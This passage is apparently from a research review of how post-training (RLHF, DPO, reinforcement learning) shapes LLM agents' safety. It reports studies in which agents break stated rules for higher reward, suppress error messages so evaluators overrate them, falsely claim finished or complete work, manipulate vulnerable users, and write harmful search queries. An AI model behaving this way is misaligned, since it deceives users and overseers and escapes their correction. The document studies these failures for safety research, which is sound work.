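Human judgement also influences some open models in a less formal way. Olmo 3's developers tried candidate checkpoints by hand in what they call a "vibe test". They started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They then chose the final model using average scores, response length and another vibe test. These tests let people reject a model whose faults the benchmarks miss, but they provide no training signal about which responses or actions caused the problem.

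### Why the stages are hard to separate

The measured gain from each training stage depends partly on the order of the stages. *Olmo 3* reports a rare test of this with the 7B reasoning model, though on general benchmarks and with one run per version. The average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, while reinforcement learning added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it. The gains from the two stages overlapped slightly, and measuring the stages in sequence attributes the overlap to the earlier one.

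Most recipes follow only one sequence of training stages, so they cannot separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, including DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO. It examines which values the models favour, and nobody appears to have published the same design for tool use. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) keeps the preference data fixed and changes the design of the network, so it helps compare networks but does not measure how much the data contributes.

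The starting models differ too. Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air began from base models, so their developers could document all later training. Davinci-Tool, AgentRL and Thomson began from models that other companies had already trained to follow instructions, so their starting scores already include any effect of human feedback in that earlier training. The small gain from DPO in Davinci-Tool therefore measures only the effect of 1,150 additional comparisons, not the value of preference tuning as a whole.

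Test conditions add further uncertainty. Chang and colleagues did not run the same tests at every stage, and they warn against crediting a single stage with changes that span several. On τ²-Bench, another language model plays the customer, and they found that using a different model for that role changed the scores. A difference of one or two points between checkpoints could easily come from the tests themselves.

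The largest gap is in evidence about human feedback itself. Olmo 3 used preferences supplied by models, Davinci-Tool used a program to check results, and Rufus-Air used scores from an existing reward model. None of these projects varied the amount or quality of human comparisons while keeping everything else the same, so their scores cannot show whether people's judgements of an agent's runs would add more than these substitutes did. The nearest evidence on human ratings of an agent's work is still WebGPT's modest gain from reinforcement learning in 2021.

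## Search agents: what later training on task success does to instruction-tuned behaviour

Training on task results can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but it also changes the weights set by instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models usually refuse harmful requests. Rewarding correct answers does not reward refusal, so this later training could weaken the tendency to refuse. Search agents are useful for testing this because developers often train them this way, and because each search query is an action that researchers can read and score.

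### Training models to search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) started with instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They trained these models with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. The models could write a query, read the results, search again and then answer. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned at most 0.3. The training questions were harmless, and the reward did not account for safety.

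The researchers then gave the models 871 harmful requests from public test sets. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, how harmless the whole response was, and how harmless each search query was, on a scale where 100 is safest. Its scores correlated well (0.82 to 0.88) with those of two human raters on a sample of 100 requests, though the human raters were somewhat stricter.

Under ordinary conditions, the models still refused harmful requests after search training. The 7B Qwen model's refusal score was 91.8 before the training and 92.5 after it, and Llama's was 96.2 before and 97.1 after. When asked how to launder money, the search-trained Qwen declined and searched for the legal consequences of money laundering. The instruction-tuned model had redirected such requests the same way in its written replies, so the behaviour had carried over to search. The searches themselves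 scored lower for safety, averaging 72.3 for Qwen and 41.3 for Llama.

The habit broke down when something led the model to search before it could refuse. The search safety of the 7B Qwen model then fell as low as 22.7, 68.6% below 72.3, and Llama's fell to 12.6. The models wrote queries that closely matched the harmful request and often followed them with more specific ones. Larger models were not reliably safer. The 14B Qwen model scored 22.8 under ordinary conditions and 8.8 when it searched first.

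The paper presents the 68.6% as a fall relative to the instruction-tuned models, but the figure matches a comparison of the search-trained model with and without this condition. The instruction-tuned Qwen also did badly when it searched first, scoring about 36 or 37, so much of the fall comes from the condition rather than the training. The search-trained Qwen scored lower on average at each of the first five searches, so search training did make things worse, but by much less than 68.6%.

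Refusals and harmful searches could also appear in the same response. In one test, the researchers made Qwen's reply open with a refusal that led straight into a search. Its refusal score was again 92.5, but its search safety score was only 46.0, so checking only for refusals would have missed the harmful searches.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that giving a model a search tool, with no further training, made harmful outputs up to twice as common as when it answered from memory. After training only for correct answers, they were up to three times as common. Part of the risk therefore comes from the tool itself, since a model may summarise harmful material it retrieves.

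### What changed inside the models

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. A query that closely follows the user's wording usually finds the answer to a factual question, so training makes such queries more common. When the request is harmful, a query that follows its wording is harmful too. The effect was stronger with GRPO than with PPO, possibly because GRPO gives every token in a successful run the same credit.

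To look for the change inside the network, the researchers recorded the instruction-tuned models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the point where a search begins. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless searches, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of this direction while the instruction-tuned model ran changed its queries and raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. In Qwen, the direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal, which may be why a refusal and a harmful search can occur together.

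By step 200 of search training, the models' activations were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of this direction as those of the instruction-tuned models, while accuracy on ordinary questions had risen. The researchers conclude that training strengthened a tendency the models already had.

This explanation is less certain because the paper defines the direction as pointing from harmless searches towards harmful ones, yet adding it made searches safer and subtracting it made them less safe. The direction might partly track whether the model recognises a request as harmful, or the paper's signs may be inconsistent. The behavioural results don't depend on which of these is true.

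The researchers also used the direction to change the reward:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, projection onto the harmful direction)

A frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model computes each query's activations, and the projection measures how far they point towards harmful searches. The constant λ, set to 16, controls the size of the penalty. About 10% of Qwen's harmless training queries and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, so the models could learn from the penalty without any harmful examples. After 200 steps, Qwen scored 39.7 for search safety when it searched first, compared with 37.0 for the instruction-tuned model. Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

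The penalty therefore undid the damage from search training, but it left the models about as unsafe in this condition as they had been before that training. The researchers also tried a random direction, which brought no improvement. This is a weak control because no training query fell on the direction's positive side, so the model never received a penalty. Nobody has yet tested the method against users who try to get around it.

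### Safety training that lasted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, mostly didn't find the similar erosion he had expected. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. A careful agent would look for the right dose or ask for it.

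Plaut had planned to test whether later training would make safe models unsafe. But his four starting models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, already scored poorly on safety despite their developers' safety training. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record, which earned 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. All 19 open models he tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

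He therefore had to teach safe behaviour first. He collected 3,888 runs from 27 models, had two judge models score each run for safety and helpfulness, and paired runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He trained the four models with DPO on the safety pairs and then on the helpfulness pairs. He tested them on tasks held out from training, using the judge that had not supplied the training scores. After safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new metformin dose.

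To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut defined

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training removed the whole gain from safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on the gain. For example, if safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a persistence of 0.84 would mean a score of 2.34 after both. Persistence averaged 0.84 at both tested settings of β and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across individual models.

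The experiment covers one benchmark, one training method and fairly small models. Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much, though he doubts it.

### Why the results differ

These two studies are compatible because they test different things. Yang and colleagues measured whether agents avoid harmful searches when given a harmful request. The large fall in avoidance appeared only when the model searched before it could refuse, and under ordinary conditions the search-trained models kept refusing. Plaut mostly measured whether agents take care with legitimate requests, and he did not require them to search first. He describes his work as a new line of analysis, not a contradiction of earlier findings.

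The earlier training also differed. Plaut's models learned safe behaviour on tool-use tasks much like those in the test, whereas the models in the search study had learned to refuse before they learned to search. Both sets of results fit the view that safety training holds up best in situations like those it covered. A direct test, which neither study ran, would put Plaut's safety-trained agents through reinforcement learning on task success and then measure both kinds of safety.

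Task rewards don't always erode refusals. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful prompts to test models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They report that the models reasoned better after this training and that their safety held steady or improved.

Their theoretical explanation uses the same exact solution as preference training, with the success rate as the reward, so training reweights each way of responding by e^(success rate/β). Its effect on safety is then limited by

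size of the change in safety ≤ |covariance(safety, e^(success rate/β))| / average of e^(success rate/β)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose an agent that books trains is careful in half its runs and careless in the other half. If careful and careless runs succeed equally often, the covariance between carelessness and success is zero, and training leaves the mix unchanged. If careless runs succeed 90% of the time and careful ones 60%, then with β at 0.1 the share of careless runs rises from 50% to about 95%. Training on a reward that doesn't measure safety can therefore reduce it if unsafe runs succeed more often.

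This explains why training on mathematics might be harmless, since rude or dangerous answers don't help solve equations. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so the theory doesn't cover the result of the search experiment, where training on harmless questions changed how models responded to harmful requests.

### When breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which the agent can reach the goal without breaking any stated rule, but at least one run that breaks a rule scores higher than the best run that follows them all. A program confirms both properties by carrying out a run of each kind with the agent's own tools and calculating an upper limit on the score of any run that follows the rules.

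In one family of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs on a local machine or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service accepts more. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done, and the reward measures that work accurately. In another family, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. It can earn a high score by publishing an old passing report, whether or not the software works.

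Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO. One version learned from the task reward alone. For another, Shen subtracted 1 point from the reward of any run that broke a rule at any stage. The table gives results for the computing tasks, with 48 attempts per model under each limit. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
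|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the request limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any permitted run could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Met the goal within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the agent more productive even when the higher limit allowed the extra requests. A developer who checked only the amount of work would see steady progress and miss the rise in violations. On the software tasks, the number of attempts in which the agent broke the rules rose from 1 of 48 to all 48, and the agent did far less repair work.

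The agent also learned to break rules when only 25% of its training tasks rewarded violations. Early in training, it committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% when every task rewarded them. With the 25% share, the rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates. On nine computing tasks, the model never broke the limit in 36 attempts before training, but broke it in 32 after training.

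In theory, the penalty works if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. If the best permitted run earns 0.7 and a forbidden one earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.2 makes the permitted run score higher.

Some of what the agent learned from training with the penalty carried over to new situations. It had trained with one overall request limit, and Shen tested it with a separate limit for each account. It committed 3 profitable violations in 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the starting model and 75 for the model trained on the task reward alone. In another test, the owner changed the rules partway through, so the agent had to renew its test report and approval before publishing. The agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.2% for the starting model and 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. When the owner also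 withdrew and restored permission to use an outside service, these rates fell to 56.3%, 42.2% and 45.3%, respectively.

Transfer between very different tasks was weaker. Shen trained agents only on software repair and tested them on dividing resources between periods. The starting model broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, and training on the task reward alone raised that to 46. Adding the penalty prevented this increase but didn't bring the number below 39.

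These rates come from one small model on tasks designed to reward rule-breaking, so they don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Shen expects real training data to contain some conflicts like these, and the 25% result suggests that they can affect behaviour without being common.

### The order and mix of training

Adding the safety penalty late in training seems to work poorly. When Shen introduced it only after the agent had learned to break the rules, the agent still exceeded the request limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. An agent trained with the penalty from the start exceeded the limit in only 4 of 48. These were separate training runs with different test tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

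Plaut's results show another drawback of leaving safety until last. When he trained on helpfulness first and safety second, the models kept only 11% of the helpfulness gain at one setting and 4% at the other. The reverse order kept most of the safety gain but raised helpfulness only slightly, so neither order avoided the trade-off. Across all his training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. Training on both together followed the same trend, although the training data included runs that scored well on both. The combined dataset was much smaller, with about 2,000 to 3,600 pairs instead of 10,000 or more.

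Other projects had more success mixing safety and task training. Zhan and colleagues shuffled ordinary questions and harmful requests into one training set. Correct answers to ordinary questions earned a reward. For harmful requests, unsafe answers earned a negative score and safe ones earned 1 to 4 points depending on how helpful they were, so a bare refusal did not earn the top score. Each query also received its own reward or penalty. With a 7B model, this cut harmful outputs by more than 90%, and accuracy stayed close to that of an agent trained on correct answers alone. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also reports that using safety feedback in both SFT and reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter agent safer without reducing its general performance.

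The difference may be because these projects used reinforcement learning to score the agent's own attempts, while Plaut trained on a fixed set of comparisons, mostly from other models. Nobody has tested this directly.

As with InstructGPT, a KL penalty was no substitute for mixing in the right training data. The search agents were trained with a KL penalty calculated on harmless questions, but their searches still became less safe. To preserve a behaviour, developers probably need to include situations that call for it throughout training, including some that involve tool use.

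None of these projects used human ratings in the later stages. Language models or programs supplied the safety signals, so the results are weak evidence on whether people's judgements would protect earlier behaviour better. It is also unclear from them how much of that behaviour came from human feedback, because the starting models had been trained with a mix of methods.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the authority the user has granted, and the model's input doesn't contain that information. They want software outside the model to enforce the limits. Shen's tasks are a partial counterexample, since the instructions stated the request limit and the agent trained with the penalty made more requests when the limit rose. But that agent still exceeded the tight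 limit in 8.3% of attempts, and a service that rejected requests over the limit would have blocked all the excess requests.

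## Hidden errors: what happens when evaluators see only part of the work

Shen's penalty worked because a program checked every action the agent took. Human evaluators often see much less. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

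Evaluators who see only part of an agent's work face what researchers call partial observability. This was true of WebGPT's evaluators, who never rated the browsing, and it is true of anyone who judges an agent by its final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

### What RLHF maximises when the view is incomplete

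In their model, a run is a sequence of states. A state is the complete situation at one step, including anything the evaluator can't see, such as a discarded error message. Each state has a reward, and the rewards in a run add up to its return, G. An agent's true performance, J, is its average return over its runs.

The evaluator sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log, and different states can look the same. After reading the observations, the evaluator has a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible run. The value the evaluator sees in the run is then

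G_obs = sum over possible runs of (believed probability of that run × its true return G)

The evaluator compares runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, and reinforcement learning maximises its average, J_obs, instead of J.

When evaluators see only part of the work, the reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help. This differs from the problem Stiennon and colleagues produced, in which summarisers exploited the reward model's errors.

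Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The evaluator reads only the log and thinks the installation has a 90% chance of working if the log shows no errors, so a log without errors scores 0.9. A log with a visible error scores 0. The table compares an agent that shows its errors with two that suppress them.

| Agent | True average return (J) | Average rating (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
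|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, succeeds 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Suppresses errors, succeeds 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Suppresses errors, succeeds 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Suppressing errors raises the average rating from 0.54 to 0.9 without increasing the success rate. An agent that suppresses errors and succeeds only 30% of the time also averages 0.9, so installing the program properly no longer earns a higher rating.

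### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two columns separate two kinds of mistake. Overestimation is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults, each relative to a reference agent:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent has a higher average overestimation and a higher J_obs than the reference.
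- Overjustification: the agent has a lower average underestimation but also a lower J than the reference.

The agent that suppresses errors and succeeds 60% of the time shows deceptive inflation relative to the agent that shows them. For overjustification, the paper gives the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

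*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives a related definition for single actions, in which an action interferes with observation if another available action would have given the human more information about the state. Discarding error messages also fits this definition.

The main theorem compares the agent with the highest J_obs to the agent with the highest J. If neither is also the best by the other measure, the agent that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses one identity:

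average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The agent that RLHF favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best agent, so the difference J_obs − J is larger for it. Evaluators must therefore overestimate its performance more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the truly best agent.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent sees the full state, and the same state always produces the same observation.
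- The evaluator's belief about a given log does not depend on which agent produced it. The belief itself may be sensible or not.
- The evaluator's choices are noisy only in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes.
- Developers treat these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, which is what ordinary RLHF does.
- There are unlimited comparisons, and training finds the agent with the highest possible J_obs.

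The argument also applies to DPO. However, it doesn't show how large the faults will be, and it doesn't hold if training happens to favour a truly best agent. In the table, the two agents that succeed 60% of the time have the same true return, so suppressing errors does no harm by that measure. By contrast, the paper's own example penalises hidden failures.

### The software-installation example

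An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It gets 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with a suffix on the command that discards error messages. If it hides a failure, it loses a further r points, because the user dislikes not being told.

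A successful CUDA installation leaves a message in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have hidden a failure. The evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the hidden failure. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two cases, both with r = 1.

| Action | True return, case 1 | As it looks, case 1 | True return, case 2 | As it looks, case 2 |
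|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time and p_hide is 0.5. The best action is to try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF favours hiding them, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator values a run that ends in a visible failure at −4, but a silent log at −2 because the agent might simply have stopped.

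Hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, RLHF favours showing errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. With r = 0, RLHF favours hiding errors unless the evaluator is certain that the log hides a failure. Suspicion therefore discourages hiding only if the evaluator also considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one.

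In case 2, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and p_hide is 0.9. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would probably take the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. This suspicion leads RLHF to favour overjustification, where the agent tries to install CUDA with normal logging, which usually fails but proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

A companion example shows that RLHF can favour the wrong action however much or little the evaluator trusts a silent log. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator dislikes reading one. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and a detailed log of a success loses 1 point. The right action is a quiet installation, but RLHF favours the detailed log if the evaluator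 thinks silence has less than a 30% chance of meaning success. Above 30%, it favours skipping NumPy, because a silent log then earns credit without the risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues also trained small simulated agents on both examples with a simulated evaluator. The agents' behaviour switched where the theory predicted, except at four settings in the NumPy example.

### When the evaluator knows that errors may be hidden

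In the first installation case, suppose the evaluator learns that agents may suppress errors and lowers the rating of a clean log from 0.9 to 0.6. The agent that shows errors then averages 0.36, and the agents that suppress them average 0.6. Suppression still earns a higher average, as it would at any clean-log rating above 0, because the evaluator cannot tell an honest agent's clean log from one with the errors removed. The lower rating mainly reduces the credit the honest agent gets for its real successes.

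Better evidence would help more. If every successful installation ended with a test that the agent couldn't fake, the evaluator could give 1 for a passed test and 0 for anything else. The two agents with a 60% success rate would average 0.6, and the one with a 30% success rate 0.3. Even a small penalty for hiding errors would then make showing them the better choice.

In theory, an evaluator could also correct the ratings by reasoning perfectly from full knowledge of the agent's policy and the environment. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J. This evaluator would rate a clean log 1 if it came from the agent that shows errors, 0.6 if it came from the suppressing agent with a 60% success rate, and 0.3 if it came from the other suppressing agent. The paper calls this case unrealistic. It would also be hard to build into training, since a reward model that reads only the log must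 give identical logs the same score, and one trained on older comparisons reflects evaluators' beliefs about an older agent.

### Noisy judges and incomplete training

Real evaluators don't calculate expected returns as the researchers assume, but the researchers consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They give an example in which training fails to favour the best action even if evaluators choose consistently between observations. The best action usually produces one observation and occasionally another. A worse action always produces the first, and a third action always produces the second. Whichever observation evaluators prefer, training favours the action that always produces it, because that action is more reliable than the best one.

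The evaluators in the paper's model can't investigate, whereas a real user can rerun a command, open the program or ask the agent what it did. One possible remedy in the paper is to let evaluators question the agent, but this works only if the agent answers honestly. The model also doesn't let the agent tell the evaluator what happened, which makes it too optimistic for language-model agents that write their own reports.

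The theorem assumes full optimisation. It shows which behaviour the ratings favour, but how far the agent moves towards that behaviour depends heavily on the strength of training. Suppose the starting model suppresses errors in one run in a thousand. In the first installation case, suppression has an average reward 0.36 higher (0.9 rather than 0.54). According to the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training raises the share of runs with suppression to only about 3.5% when β is 0.1, but to more than 99% when β is 0.03.

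### Recovering what the evaluator wants

Developers might correct for the incomplete view if they knew what evaluators believed. They can infer from an evaluator's choices how good each log looks to that evaluator. This value is an average of the true returns, weighted by how likely the evaluator believes each one to be. If developers know the weights, they can try to solve for the true returns.

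Lang and colleagues show exactly when this works. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, the choices determine the true return only up to a constant, which is harmless, and a remainder they call the ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker(B) ∩ im(Γ)

The matrix B converts the true returns of runs into the expected returns that the evaluator sees, and ker(B) contains every change to the returns that leaves those expectations the same. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of individual states, so im(Γ) contains every set of returns that some choice of rewards could produce. If ker(B) and im(Γ) have only zero in common, developers can recover the true return.

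In the CUDA example, the evaluator's choices can't determine the true rewards, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. The true rewards are 10 points for success either way, but 20 points for success with suppression and 0 for success without it would lead to the same choices, since the average is still 10. An agent trained on those rewards would hide errors. In the NumPy example, runs that the evaluator can identify reveal the value of stopping after Python, so the only unknown left to solve for is the value of a quiet success.

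The researchers tested the correction on four versions of these examples, again with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three versions, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because several sets of rewards still fitted the evaluator's choices. When this kind of ambiguity remains, a developer could choose rewards that fit every comparison and still end up with a worse agent than ordinary RLHF would produce. Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered return if there is no such ambiguity.

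The correction also requires a probability for every possible run behind every log, which nobody could specify for a real agent. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the program works and whether the agent hid an error. Suppose an evaluator rates one log 0.8, believing that it shows a working program to degree 0.9 and a hidden error to degree 0.1, and rates another log 0.2, believing that the degrees are 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator must then value a working program at +1 and a hidden error at −1. If all the logs showed the two features in the same proportion, nobody could work out the two values from the ratings.

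Developers don't know evaluators' features either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute for them is good enough if it can represent every pattern of values and ratings that the true features could produce, and the ratings leave no ambiguity in the substitute. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

### Tests with language models

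In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct remedy by showing evaluators more of what happened. They trained Llama models to give shopping advice. The adviser could see a table of product features, but the customer, simulated by a larger Llama model, could not. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One adviser told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, though neither did.

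When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and true value rose together. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even when it is inaccurate, because the adviser's words do not influence it. An AI model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment does not show how human raters would have responded, a question other researchers have tested directly. However, people in an online study made better purchases and were more satisfied with the adviser trained on simulated outcomes.

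Limited observation can also mislead developers who check a model's behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who read a small sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

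Agents can also learn to exploit unobserved steps when they are trained without human ratings. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a forbidden tool that supplied the answers to search questions. Reinforcement learning on the final result raised the tool's use from under 1% of runs to at least 99.7%. The models presented the answers as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of runs, so anyone reading the full runs could have seen most of the violations.

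Evaluators who rely on current agents' reports would often be misled. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents based on 12 recent models to review sets of files and checked which files they opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

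In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, the agent said its changes ensured that the necessary database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every command meant to create the tables.

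These mistakes tend to make the agent's work look better than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Deceptive inflation would produce this pattern, but these three studies examined finished models trained on a mix of rewards, so they can't show that evaluators' limited view caused it. An agent that lost track of which files it had read, or never tested its code, could make some of the same false claims.

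## Does human feedback teach models to mislead? An experiment and its failed replication

To test whether human feedback makes a model more misleading, people must judge the model's outputs before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for reading comprehension and programming, and reported that training made wrong outputs more convincing but hardly made correct ones more common. Three other researchers later found faults in the experiments' code that could have produced this result. When they corrected one of the experiments, training made the model much more accurate.

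### Correctness, human judgement and reward

The experiment separates three measures of the same output:

- Correctness: whether the output is right, according to an answer key from people who had no time limit, or a full set of program tests.
- Human judgement: whether a person with limited time thinks it is right.
- Training reward: the automatic score that stands in for human judgement during reinforcement learning.

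A model can raise its reward without becoming more correct, as the over-trained summarisers of Stiennon and colleagues did. People easily noticed that those summaries were bad. The danger is greater if the reward model has learned a human weakness, such as trusting any argument that contains statistics, because outputs that exploit the reward model will fool people too. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Their evaluators could see everything they needed to judge an output, unlike those in the theory of unseen errors, but had little time to check it.

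### The experiment

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on human-written arguments and then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

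For programming, the researchers used Deepseek-Coder-7B and problems from APPS, which come with 34 tests on average. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63). But it used no human ratings, so it was a weak task reward designed to resemble human feedback.

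Human evaluators then judged the results. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at 250 words a minute. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

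| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise.

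A few careless evaluators can't explain the increase in errors either. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the people in each setting. They rose for nine of the ten programmers, though with such a small group the result was only just statistically significant. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

One reading question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a loose argument about publishers' savings, while the trained model added invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because of the statistics. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it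 passed every test the evaluator wrote. The program was also harder to read because it used nested loops instead of a helper function, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

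### Faults in the code

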